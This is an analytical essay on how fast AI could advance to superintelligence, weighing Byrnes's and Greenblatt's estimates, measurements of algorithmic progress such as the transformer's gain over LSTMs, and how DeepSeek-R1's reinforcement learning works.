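Byrnes guesses that once the new paradigm is clearly relevant to general AI, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and zero to two years away in calendar time. He prefaces both estimates with "I dunno". Fifteen people working for two years would supply the full 30 person-years. At the low end, a single training run would take the system past both clear relevance to general AI and superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

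His compute estimate is also a guess, based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He thinks one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a powerful home computer, would be enough both to run a human-level AI at human speed and to train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what companies were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, the LLM he uses for comparison, took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, so his estimate for training is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

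Training on one gaming GPU might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and finish a run in a couple of weeks. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Ten of them at full speed would need 23 days, which roughly matches his estimate.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime, which is 15 times Byrnes's number. At that figure, one run would take nearly a year on ten H100s, or two weeks on about 250. This would slow down a very small team but would be no obstacle to a well-funded start-up. Another commenter argues that counting operations is misleading because the brain has a huge number of long-distance connections, which a single GPU cannot simulate quickly. If so, a gaming GPU would not be enough even if the operation count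 is right.

### Recalcitrance

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on AI systems that improve AI. Byrnes explains why his does not with a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if effort grows or if each improvement becomes easier. The formula is qualitative because neither quantity has an agreed unit, but person-years of research give a rough idea of both.

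*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which LLM companies reach superintelligence within a few years, even though recalcitrance is high. According to Byrnes, the scenario implies millions of person-years of research between the first clearly relevant systems and superintelligence. If the research took two million person-years, 10,000 researchers would need 200 years. To finish in one year, the companies would need AI systems that do as much research as two million people. The scenario is fast because optimization power rises sharply as AI takes over the research.

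Byrnes estimates that getting from the new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 30 person-years of work. If the work could be divided evenly, 30 people could finish it in a year without any help from AI. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further progress, would be so low that an ordinary research effort would be enough. His estimate doesn't include finding the new paradigm, which he agrees is hard.

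Byrnes expects AI systems that can do excellent AI research to appear before the end of this stretch, and thinks they could shorten it. But he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much weight on them. In his view, an AI becomes that good at research through a general competence that also makes it good at everything else, so the critical change has already happened by then.

### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He agrees that there is plenty of room above human ability but disagrees that a simple core would mean a short development time. He writes that someone could explain much of what makes modern LLMs work in a 30-page guide, but it still took many years of research to develop them.

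He also doubts that developers would make an early version learn from scratch. They would probably combine it with LLMs or modify it to learn more directly from human data. He thinks even the human brain would probably perform better if someone adapted its algorithm and trained it with 10^26 FLOP of imitation learning on the best available data. A crude version would then become useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, and progress would partly follow the existing trend.

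Byrnes imagines installing an imitation module in Alice's brain that makes her automatically repeat what Bob says. He expects it would get in the way of her understanding. He therefore thinks that a system that includes imitation would be no better than an LLM. Such a system would not count against his claim, which concerns only what happens after the new AI does impressive things that LLMs can't. He is equally sceptical about transplanting parts of the brain's design into LLMs, because he thinks the cortex is what matters and LLM researchers already know about the other useful parts, such as learning from reward.

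Greenblatt uses "imitation" more broadly. Training on miscellaneous computer code makes LLMs better at many other things, so they must learn more from it than phrases to repeat. People also learn from other people's behaviour. Byrnes calls this kind of learning prediction, but Greenblatt thinks the name doesn't matter as long as human data helps the system pass more gradually through the human range.

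Greenblatt is more convincing here, because developers would have strong reasons to look for any way to use the data they already own. His reply is weaker for the period before a brain-like system understands language. Text would be of little use to the system until then, and teaching it language may turn out to be most of the work.

His other main point is that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will probably use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research. The first working version of an algorithm is usually inefficient, and companies with huge data centres can compensate by using more chips.

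*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers some indirect support. The important innovations it tested in small experiments account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Some of the rest comes from methods whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer. If a new algorithm's advantage also grew with scale, a researcher with one GPU might never notice how good it was.

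If the first useful version needed a giant cluster, a small team in a basement could not produce it, but it could still be a large jump in capability. Large data centres already exist, and a company could move a promising algorithm from a few chips to tens of thousands within months. Greenblatt acknowledges that this kind of scaling could be fast.

### How wide the human range is

Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero depends on how quickly a system passes from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt objects that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the range of human skill, and that earlier programs played quite well by using human games and rules of thumb.

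He also estimates how much compute this transition takes. He measures ability in standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2 percent of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. He places a skilled Go player two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. He thinks AlphaZero gained perhaps two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

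For AI systems that match top humans at intellectual work in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, covering the same distance would take about 38,000 times as much compute. For Byrnes to be right, the gain would have to be closer to the Go figure, or larger.

There is also evidence for rapid progress. Greenblatt notes that one version of AlphaGo Zero, which also learned without human games, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to slightly better than the best within 25 hours of a single training run. He warns that comparing two moments in the same run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and that the final version used a larger network and far more training. Even so, the run is a real example of what Byrnes considers possible. But a Go program can quickly play millions of practice games,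 each with a clear winner, whereas a system learning to run a company would get feedback much more slowly.

Byrnes suggests that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs and his new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that in that case LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. This is very different from a scenario in which a small team surprises an unprepared world.

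### The missing rate-limiter

Byrnes asks those who expect a smooth takeoff what would keep progress slow. If an ingredient such as speed or copying is an easy source of ability, developers can add it early, as Christiano would expect, and something else will then hold the system back. But the ingredients can't all be easy to add if progress is to stay slow. Byrnes argues that a smooth takeoff requires a bottleneck that lets the new paradigm do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

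Greenblatt suggests that an early version might be much less efficient than the brain. It might need 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top human experts, even while beating them at some specific tasks. Making the algorithm as efficient as the brain would take time, and developers who needed more compute in the meantime might have to wait for factories to make more chips.

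Another commenter suggests that the brain might use around 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover and each making the system somewhat smarter. Developers who had found only some of them might have an AI that is extremely expensive to run or about as capable as an unskilled worker. The commenter expects useful intermediate stages because evolution changes a design in small steps and keeps only changes that help, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. The commenter concedes that one of them could still account for most of the value.

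Another reply in the same discussion is that researchers might not repeat evolution's order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers originally developed the engine from simpler ones that worked. A rat's brain may also already contain all the fundamental ideas, and evolution may have needed the rest of the time for practical matters such as supplying a larger brain with oxygen. If so, AI developers could go from rat-level to human-level AI mainly by adding chips.

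Byrnes also claims that if researchers get stuck, they can quickly find the remaining tricks in the neuroscience literature, which has about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. They would first need to understand in outline how the brain works things out. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. His doubt seems reasonable, since a paper that describes how a type of cell behaves may not explain what the behaviour is for, or whether a program needs it.

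In February 2026, Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he describes two schools of thought. One holds that people who try to do something with machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that thousands of person-years of small discoveries remain and add up to gains of many orders of magnitude. Byrnes belongs to the first school, and he thinks the history of LLMs supports it once we separate better algorithms from better data and from engineering for new hardware.

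Byrnes adds two reasons why a brain-like AI should improve faster than LLMs did: its abilities would not depend on training data, and its training runs would be so cheap that researchers could try many ideas quickly. Both reasons assume the kind of AI he expects, so they do little to persuade someone like Greenblatt, who thinks early versions would use human data and very large clusters. Byrnes acknowledges that analogies with LLMs are not terribly strong evidence for either side.

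### Closing a thousandfold gap

Much depends on how quickly a new algorithm improves. Suppose a human lifetime involves 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, and the first version of the algorithm needs 1,000 times as much to match top human experts. Its training run would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 times as much as GPT-4's. The commenter who gave the lifetime figure put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025, so the training run would cost about $200 million, which a large AI company could afford but a small academic group could not.

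If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the time needed to close the gap is log(1,000) / log(r):

| Efficiency gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3 |
| 32-fold | 2 |
| 1,000-fold | 1 |

To close the gap within Byrnes's two years, researchers would have to make the algorithm about 32 times as efficient every year, far above the three- or fourfold yearly gains often quoted for LLMs. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability level falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the data is summarised. At those rates the gap would close in 2.5 or 1.7 years. The estimate is very uncertain, and the post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

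The time until superintelligence is separate from these periods, because in the example a system that matches top experts exists from the start, and the company can use any gain in efficiency to build a stronger system instead of a cheaper one. Suppose superintelligence means three standard deviations above the best human and, as Greenblatt expects, each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations. If effective compute tripled each year at constant spending, reaching that level would take 5.2 years. If each tenfold gain added four standard deviations instead, it would take about a year and a half. A larger budget or AI systems that helped with the research would shorten both periods.

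Byrnes can argue that the first version to outdo LLMs would already be about as efficient as the brain, which would leave no thousandfold gap to close. He thinks researchers would find the easy efficiency gains while the paradigm still seemed irrelevant, because nobody would spend a year on a training run if a few months of work on the code could make it much shorter. This makes sense for small experiments. It is less clear that a company that had just found something better than LLMs would wait to make the algorithm efficient when it could get the same result with a larger cluster.

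Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. One reason is the enormous investment in earlier AI systems, which the gradual view predicted and Byrnes's view made almost no prediction about. Greenblatt counts this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, which would lower a person's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 90 percent to about 82 percent.

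He takes smaller jumps more seriously. He gives about a 10 percent chance that a new paradigm or a large algorithmic advance will cause a jump worth at least two years of overall progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He equates two years of progress with roughly 400 times the effective compute. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility of a jump.

### When a new method overtakes an old one

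A new method may not produce a sudden jump in performance. People often adopt a new technology only when it has caught up with the old one, so a chart of the best available performance can look continuous even though the underlying technology has changed completely.

Suppose an old method starts at 100 units of performance and improves by 10 percent a year, while a new one starts at 1 and doubles every year:

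| Year | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 146 | 16 | 146 |
| 7 | 195 | 128 | 195 |
| 8 | 214 | 256 | 256 |
| 9 | 236 | 512 | 512 |
| 10 | 259 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

For seven years, the new method has no effect on the best available performance. In year 8 it takes over, and the best performance rises by 31 percent, putting it about two years ahead of the old trend. After that, the best performance doubles every year. By year 10 it is 14 years ahead, but no single year has added as much as seven years to the lead. The switch causes a lasting increase in the rate of progress, but no large jump when it happens.

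A chart like this could fit both Christiano's view and Byrnes's. Someone who had followed the new method from the start would have seen it double ten times and could have predicted years in advance that it would overtake the old one, while someone who looked only at the best available systems would have had at most a year's notice. In Byrnes's scenario, the new method's line is much steeper, and very few people are watching it before it crosses the old one.

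## How much earlier changes of algorithm improved AI

The transformer is the best-documented case in AI of a new method overtaking an old one. It was published in 2017 and within a few years had replaced the LSTM, which had been a leading design for processing language. If that switch caused a sudden jump in capability, another new algorithm might too.

### How to measure the gain from a new method

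The compute-equivalent gain g, the factor by which an old method needs more compute to match a new one, follows from the two methods' scaling laws. Suppose that with compute C the old method reaches a loss of A · C^(−a) and the new one reaches B · C^(−b). Let C′ be the compute with which the old method would match the new one:

A · C′^(−a) = B · C^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a). Dividing by C gives the gain:

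g(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out, and the gain is the same in a small experiment as in a giant training run. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. (When both losses level off at the same floor, the formula applies to the part of the loss above the floor.)

In an invented example with a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the gain grows as C^0.2, so 1,000 times more compute makes it about four times larger. If the two methods are equally good at 10^18 FLOP, the new one has a fourfold gain at 10^21 and a 16-fold gain at 10^24. At 10^15 FLOP it would need four times as much compute as the old method, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would probably discard it.

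A small improvement in performance can also produce a large gain. With a = b = 0.05, the loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a method that lowers it by 5 percent at every budget has a gain of 2.8.

### The transformer's debut

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Information from the first word can affect the thousandth only if the summary keeps it through every step in between. A transformer instead uses an operation called attention, which passes information directly between tokens, however far apart they are. During training, a transformer can also process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits GPUs well.

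*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. BLEU, the usual score for translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the wording matches human translations. In the table below, an ensemble is a group of models whose outputs researchers combine.

| System | English to German | English to French | Training compute for German (FLOP) |
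|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

In English-to-German translation, the small transformer beat the best earlier single model with a sixth of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain was at least sixfold. At the three- or fourfold yearly gains often quoted for LLMs, a sixfold gain equals one to two years of algorithmic progress. The earlier single models in the comparison were all less than a year old, and their scores already ranged from 23.75 to 26.03 BLEU, so the large transformer's lead of 2.4 points also looks more like one year of progress than ten.

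The French results were less impressive. The small transformer scored lower than every earlier system in the comparison. The paper gives the large transformer's score as 41.8 in its table but 41.0 in its text, and the lower figure would put it slightly behind the best ensemble. It still scored higher than the best earlier single model, with about a fifth of the compute. On a test of grammatical parsing with only 40,000 training sentences, a transformer scored 91.3, compared with 91.7 for the best earlier system trained on the same data.

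In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues compared how well LSTMs and transformers predicted text. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. The transformer's ability to make better use of a long context became more valuable as developers moved from translating sentences to building models that process whole documents.

In scaling experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. The formula then gives b/a − 1 = 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's gain about 2.4 times larger. The researchers extrapolate a roughly 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, close to an earlier estimate of 60-fold.

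This is much more than the sixfold gain in translation, and one reason is probably that the baselines differ. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with a plain one-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012, but the systems the transformer competed with in 2017 already included several later improvements. A better recurrent network might also have kept up with the transformer for longer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a redesigned LSTM is competitive with a standard transformer. The redesigned LSTM's compute grows linearly with the length of the text, while a transformer's grows quadratically.

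The transformer therefore brought a modest jump at first, but its advantage grew for years as developers trained larger models. Anyone judging it only by its 2017 translation scores would have badly underestimated how large that advantage would become.

### Taking apart a 22,000-fold gain

In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The gain could have come from hundreds of small inventions or mostly from a few large ones. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs.

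The researchers started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Moving a step called normalization to a different place in the network had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser had reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) by 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

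Combining the separately measured gains from these inventions can exaggerate the total. Four components that should together have made the transformer 3.55 times more efficient made it only 1.33 times more efficient when the researchers changed them all at once. The researchers explain that developers designed the components to work together, so replacing just one loses more efficiency, much as a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T.

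The researchers then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20 million to see which gains depend on scale. An early-style transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so most refinements since 2017 helped about as much at small scale as at large. The exponent changed much more with the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The Chinchilla correction to Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data also matters more in larger runs, though its effect is not a simple change of exponent.

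Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings:

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions they did not test could explain the difference.

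The figure of 3,360 is far less certain than the measurements behind it. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objected that the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale could change over that range. The study's sensitivity analysis raises and lowers the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent. If the lines stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where the researchers have data, this gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also note that developers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so LSTMs might have scaled better with better settings. There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the exact share of progress this explains is uncertain.

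The benefit of one of the smaller changes, mixture-of-experts, may also depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this doubles efficiency at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies that find the gain is larger and grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one study estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP.

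Forethought also considers what would have happened without larger training runs. Based on figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training compute grew, but only 155-fold for a developer whose training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The transformer still accounted for most of the 155-fold gain.

### Why yearly estimates range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold

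Part of the disagreement is over data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. However, Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently started to contribute more.

Patel and Han tested this directly in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models on different combinations of publicly known model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the oldest data with the newest produced a gain of 12, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest produced a gain of only 3.7.

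When Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe and data directly with the newest, they found a gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. This suggests that the gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach's ablations, although Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. Small models may also benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones, which have room to learn from almost everything.

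The main estimates of the yearly gain cover quite different things:

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3 | The core learning algorithm since the transformer |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Public data and model recipes, in small experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Model designs and scaling rules from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Text prediction from 2012 to 2023 |
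| Amodei | 4 | A guess at the rate in early 2025 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 | All training, including the stages after pretraining |
| MIRI | 16 or 60 | Catching up with a capability that others already have |

Better data lowers the loss on a fixed text only a little but can greatly improve benchmark scores, so estimates of progress based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on loss. Estimates that cover only pretraining also miss gains from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks.

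Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier because followers know what works and can learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, although BERT had to be trained first. Distillation cannot fully explain the rapid progress, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

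The statistics are also unreliable. One common method picks a capability level and tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Because there are only a few models at each level, this method has produced estimates of progress as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's own 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. He now calls this assumption clearly false, and a critic has argued that correcting for it could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

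Even with perfect data, the measured rate of algorithmic progress would depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The measured rate can therefore be high even in a year when nobody invents anything.

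### Byrnes's account of LLM progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm probably produced less than a tenfold gain in efficiency between 2018 and early 2026. He argues that LLM research has not produced a long series of small inventions that each make learning more efficient.

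He attributes the rest to other kinds of work. Developers found ways to handle longer texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify. They collected better data and added abilities, such as reasoning and image recognition, that he does not count as efficiency. They also kept adapting their software to new chips, but he thinks the gains from this are limited because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity.

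Amodei's fourfold yearly gain would multiply to about 16,000 over seven years, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. He suspects that the estimate counts some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buy more chips, drop to 40 percent because of communication problems between the chips, and then return to 60. It might record the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the extra chips already account for the larger training run. Commenters replied that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained an LLM himself.

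Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for five, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for eight. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account could fit the reduction, so they are not independent evidence for it.

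One commenter objected that Gundlach's study tested only six innovations, and listed 15 others from three recent models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. These included the Muon optimiser, which might double efficiency by itself. Gundlach answered that the study covered progress up to 2023 and that his team considers many of the later methods important. Byrnes then raised his estimate for the core algorithm from a gain of three to five times to one of ten times. Such a large revision within days shows how imprecise estimates from outside the companies are.

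### What this implies for smoothness

If Byrnes and Gundlach are roughly right, a few large changes produced most of the improvement from algorithms, and their benefits arrived gradually because developers increased compute gradually. Discoveries in AI would then have been much less regular than the trend in capability. Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress "more punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest.

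The transformer could have caused a much larger jump if it had been invented later. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, companies might meanwhile have scaled up LSTMs to the compute they actually used for transformers. On Gundlach's extrapolation, switching to transformers would then have brought a gain of about 350-fold almost at once. Greenblatt equates a 400-fold gain with two years of overall AI progress, so this would have been a jump of nearly two years.

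But such a long delay is unlikely. Forethought argues that scaling makes this kind of invention easier to find. At today's scale, even a very poor version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times more efficient, instead of 1,000 times. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern. Byrnes notes that the mistake it fixed made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers found the mistake fairly soon afterward.

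This protects against a surprise only if people try early versions of the new method on large computers. If a method does worse than LLMs in every cheap test, companies have little reason to spend $100 million on a larger test. Larger tests would also give no warning if, as in Yudkowsky's examples, the method did not work at all until someone added one last idea.

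## How the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 work

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It published results but only an outline of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own reasoning models much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes two models built on the same LLM. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly. R1 is a more polished product that DeepSeek trained in several stages.

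### The training loop

Training starts with a pretrained LLM. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The developers also need many problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

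The loop then has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and an instruction to reason first and answer afterwards. It writes 16 solutions, which differ because a random draw picks each token according to the model's probabilities.
2. A program checks each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it runs the solution against a set of tests. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
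3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the rewards of the other 15.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the better solutions become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The updated model then writes solutions to new problems, and the loop repeats. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument earns the full reward.

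Each update of R1-Zero used 512 solutions, 16 for each of 32 problems. After 10,400 updates, the model had learned from about 5.3 million solutions. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimates would cost $202,000 to rent. Epoch AI had guessed that R1's RL stage cost around $1 million, which it considered remarkably little because leading companies often spend tens of millions of dollars pretraining one model. The low cost fits Amodei's point that companies were still near the start of the RL scaling curve.

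### The group-relative update

The algorithm that DeepSeek used is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It gives each solution a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or 0.433.

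| Solution | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Some programs divide by three instead of four when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

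The algorithm then divides each solution's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it. It adjusts the model to maximise the average of this ratio times the advantage, which raises the probability of the first solution and lowers that of the other three. A limit on the ratio keeps a single batch from changing the model too much, and a penalty reduces how far the model drifts from a recent copy of itself.

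Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes an unnecessary step, the update makes that step more probable too. But over millions of solutions, useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so they become more probable overall.

If all the solutions in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a share p of the group is correct, each correct solution has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A rare success therefore has a large effect. A single correct solution among 16 gets +3.87, while each of 15 correct solutions among 16 gets +0.26. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training LLMs, warns that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems with nearly uniform results. Some researchers have proposed leaving the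 division out, but the model would then learn less from problems it rarely solves.

The method also requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct solution only 1.6 percent of the time. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on its main mathematics test. These models tended to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer. Larger models improved substantially.

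Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the update in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1. PPO, the usual algorithm until then, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written solution will earn. The critic is often about as large as the model itself, and its prediction is especially hard to make when the model may later revise the beginning of a long solution. The update replaces this prediction with the group mean, which takes almost no computation. Shao and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, a much smaller gain than DeepSeek reported a year later.

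### R1-Zero's rise on AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems that have numerical answers. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts, the score was 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's RL stage contained no worked examples, but the model had seen many during pretraining. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero might have picked up part of its reasoning style from other LLMs.

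DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning works without text from earlier reasoning models by training Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. On the 2025 contest, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a clear gain without such text, though this gain was far smaller than R1-Zero's.

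Memorising contest problems cannot explain most of the improvement either. R1 solved 75 percent of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after R1 was trained.

R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words that suggest checking or doubt, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found they became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and became much more common after about 8,000 updates. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment" in which the model's reasoning changed abruptly.

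After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both accuracy and average length jumped at that point, which suggests that part of the change came simply from the model using the extra room.

The training algorithm can also favour longer solutions. The version in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong solution of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong solution of 1,000 gets. *OR Else* cites a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that makes training more token-efficient. Longer solutions therefore don't prove that every additional token helps.

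### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought and then applied reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model write new solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of them with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then did another round of training on this collection and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

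| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
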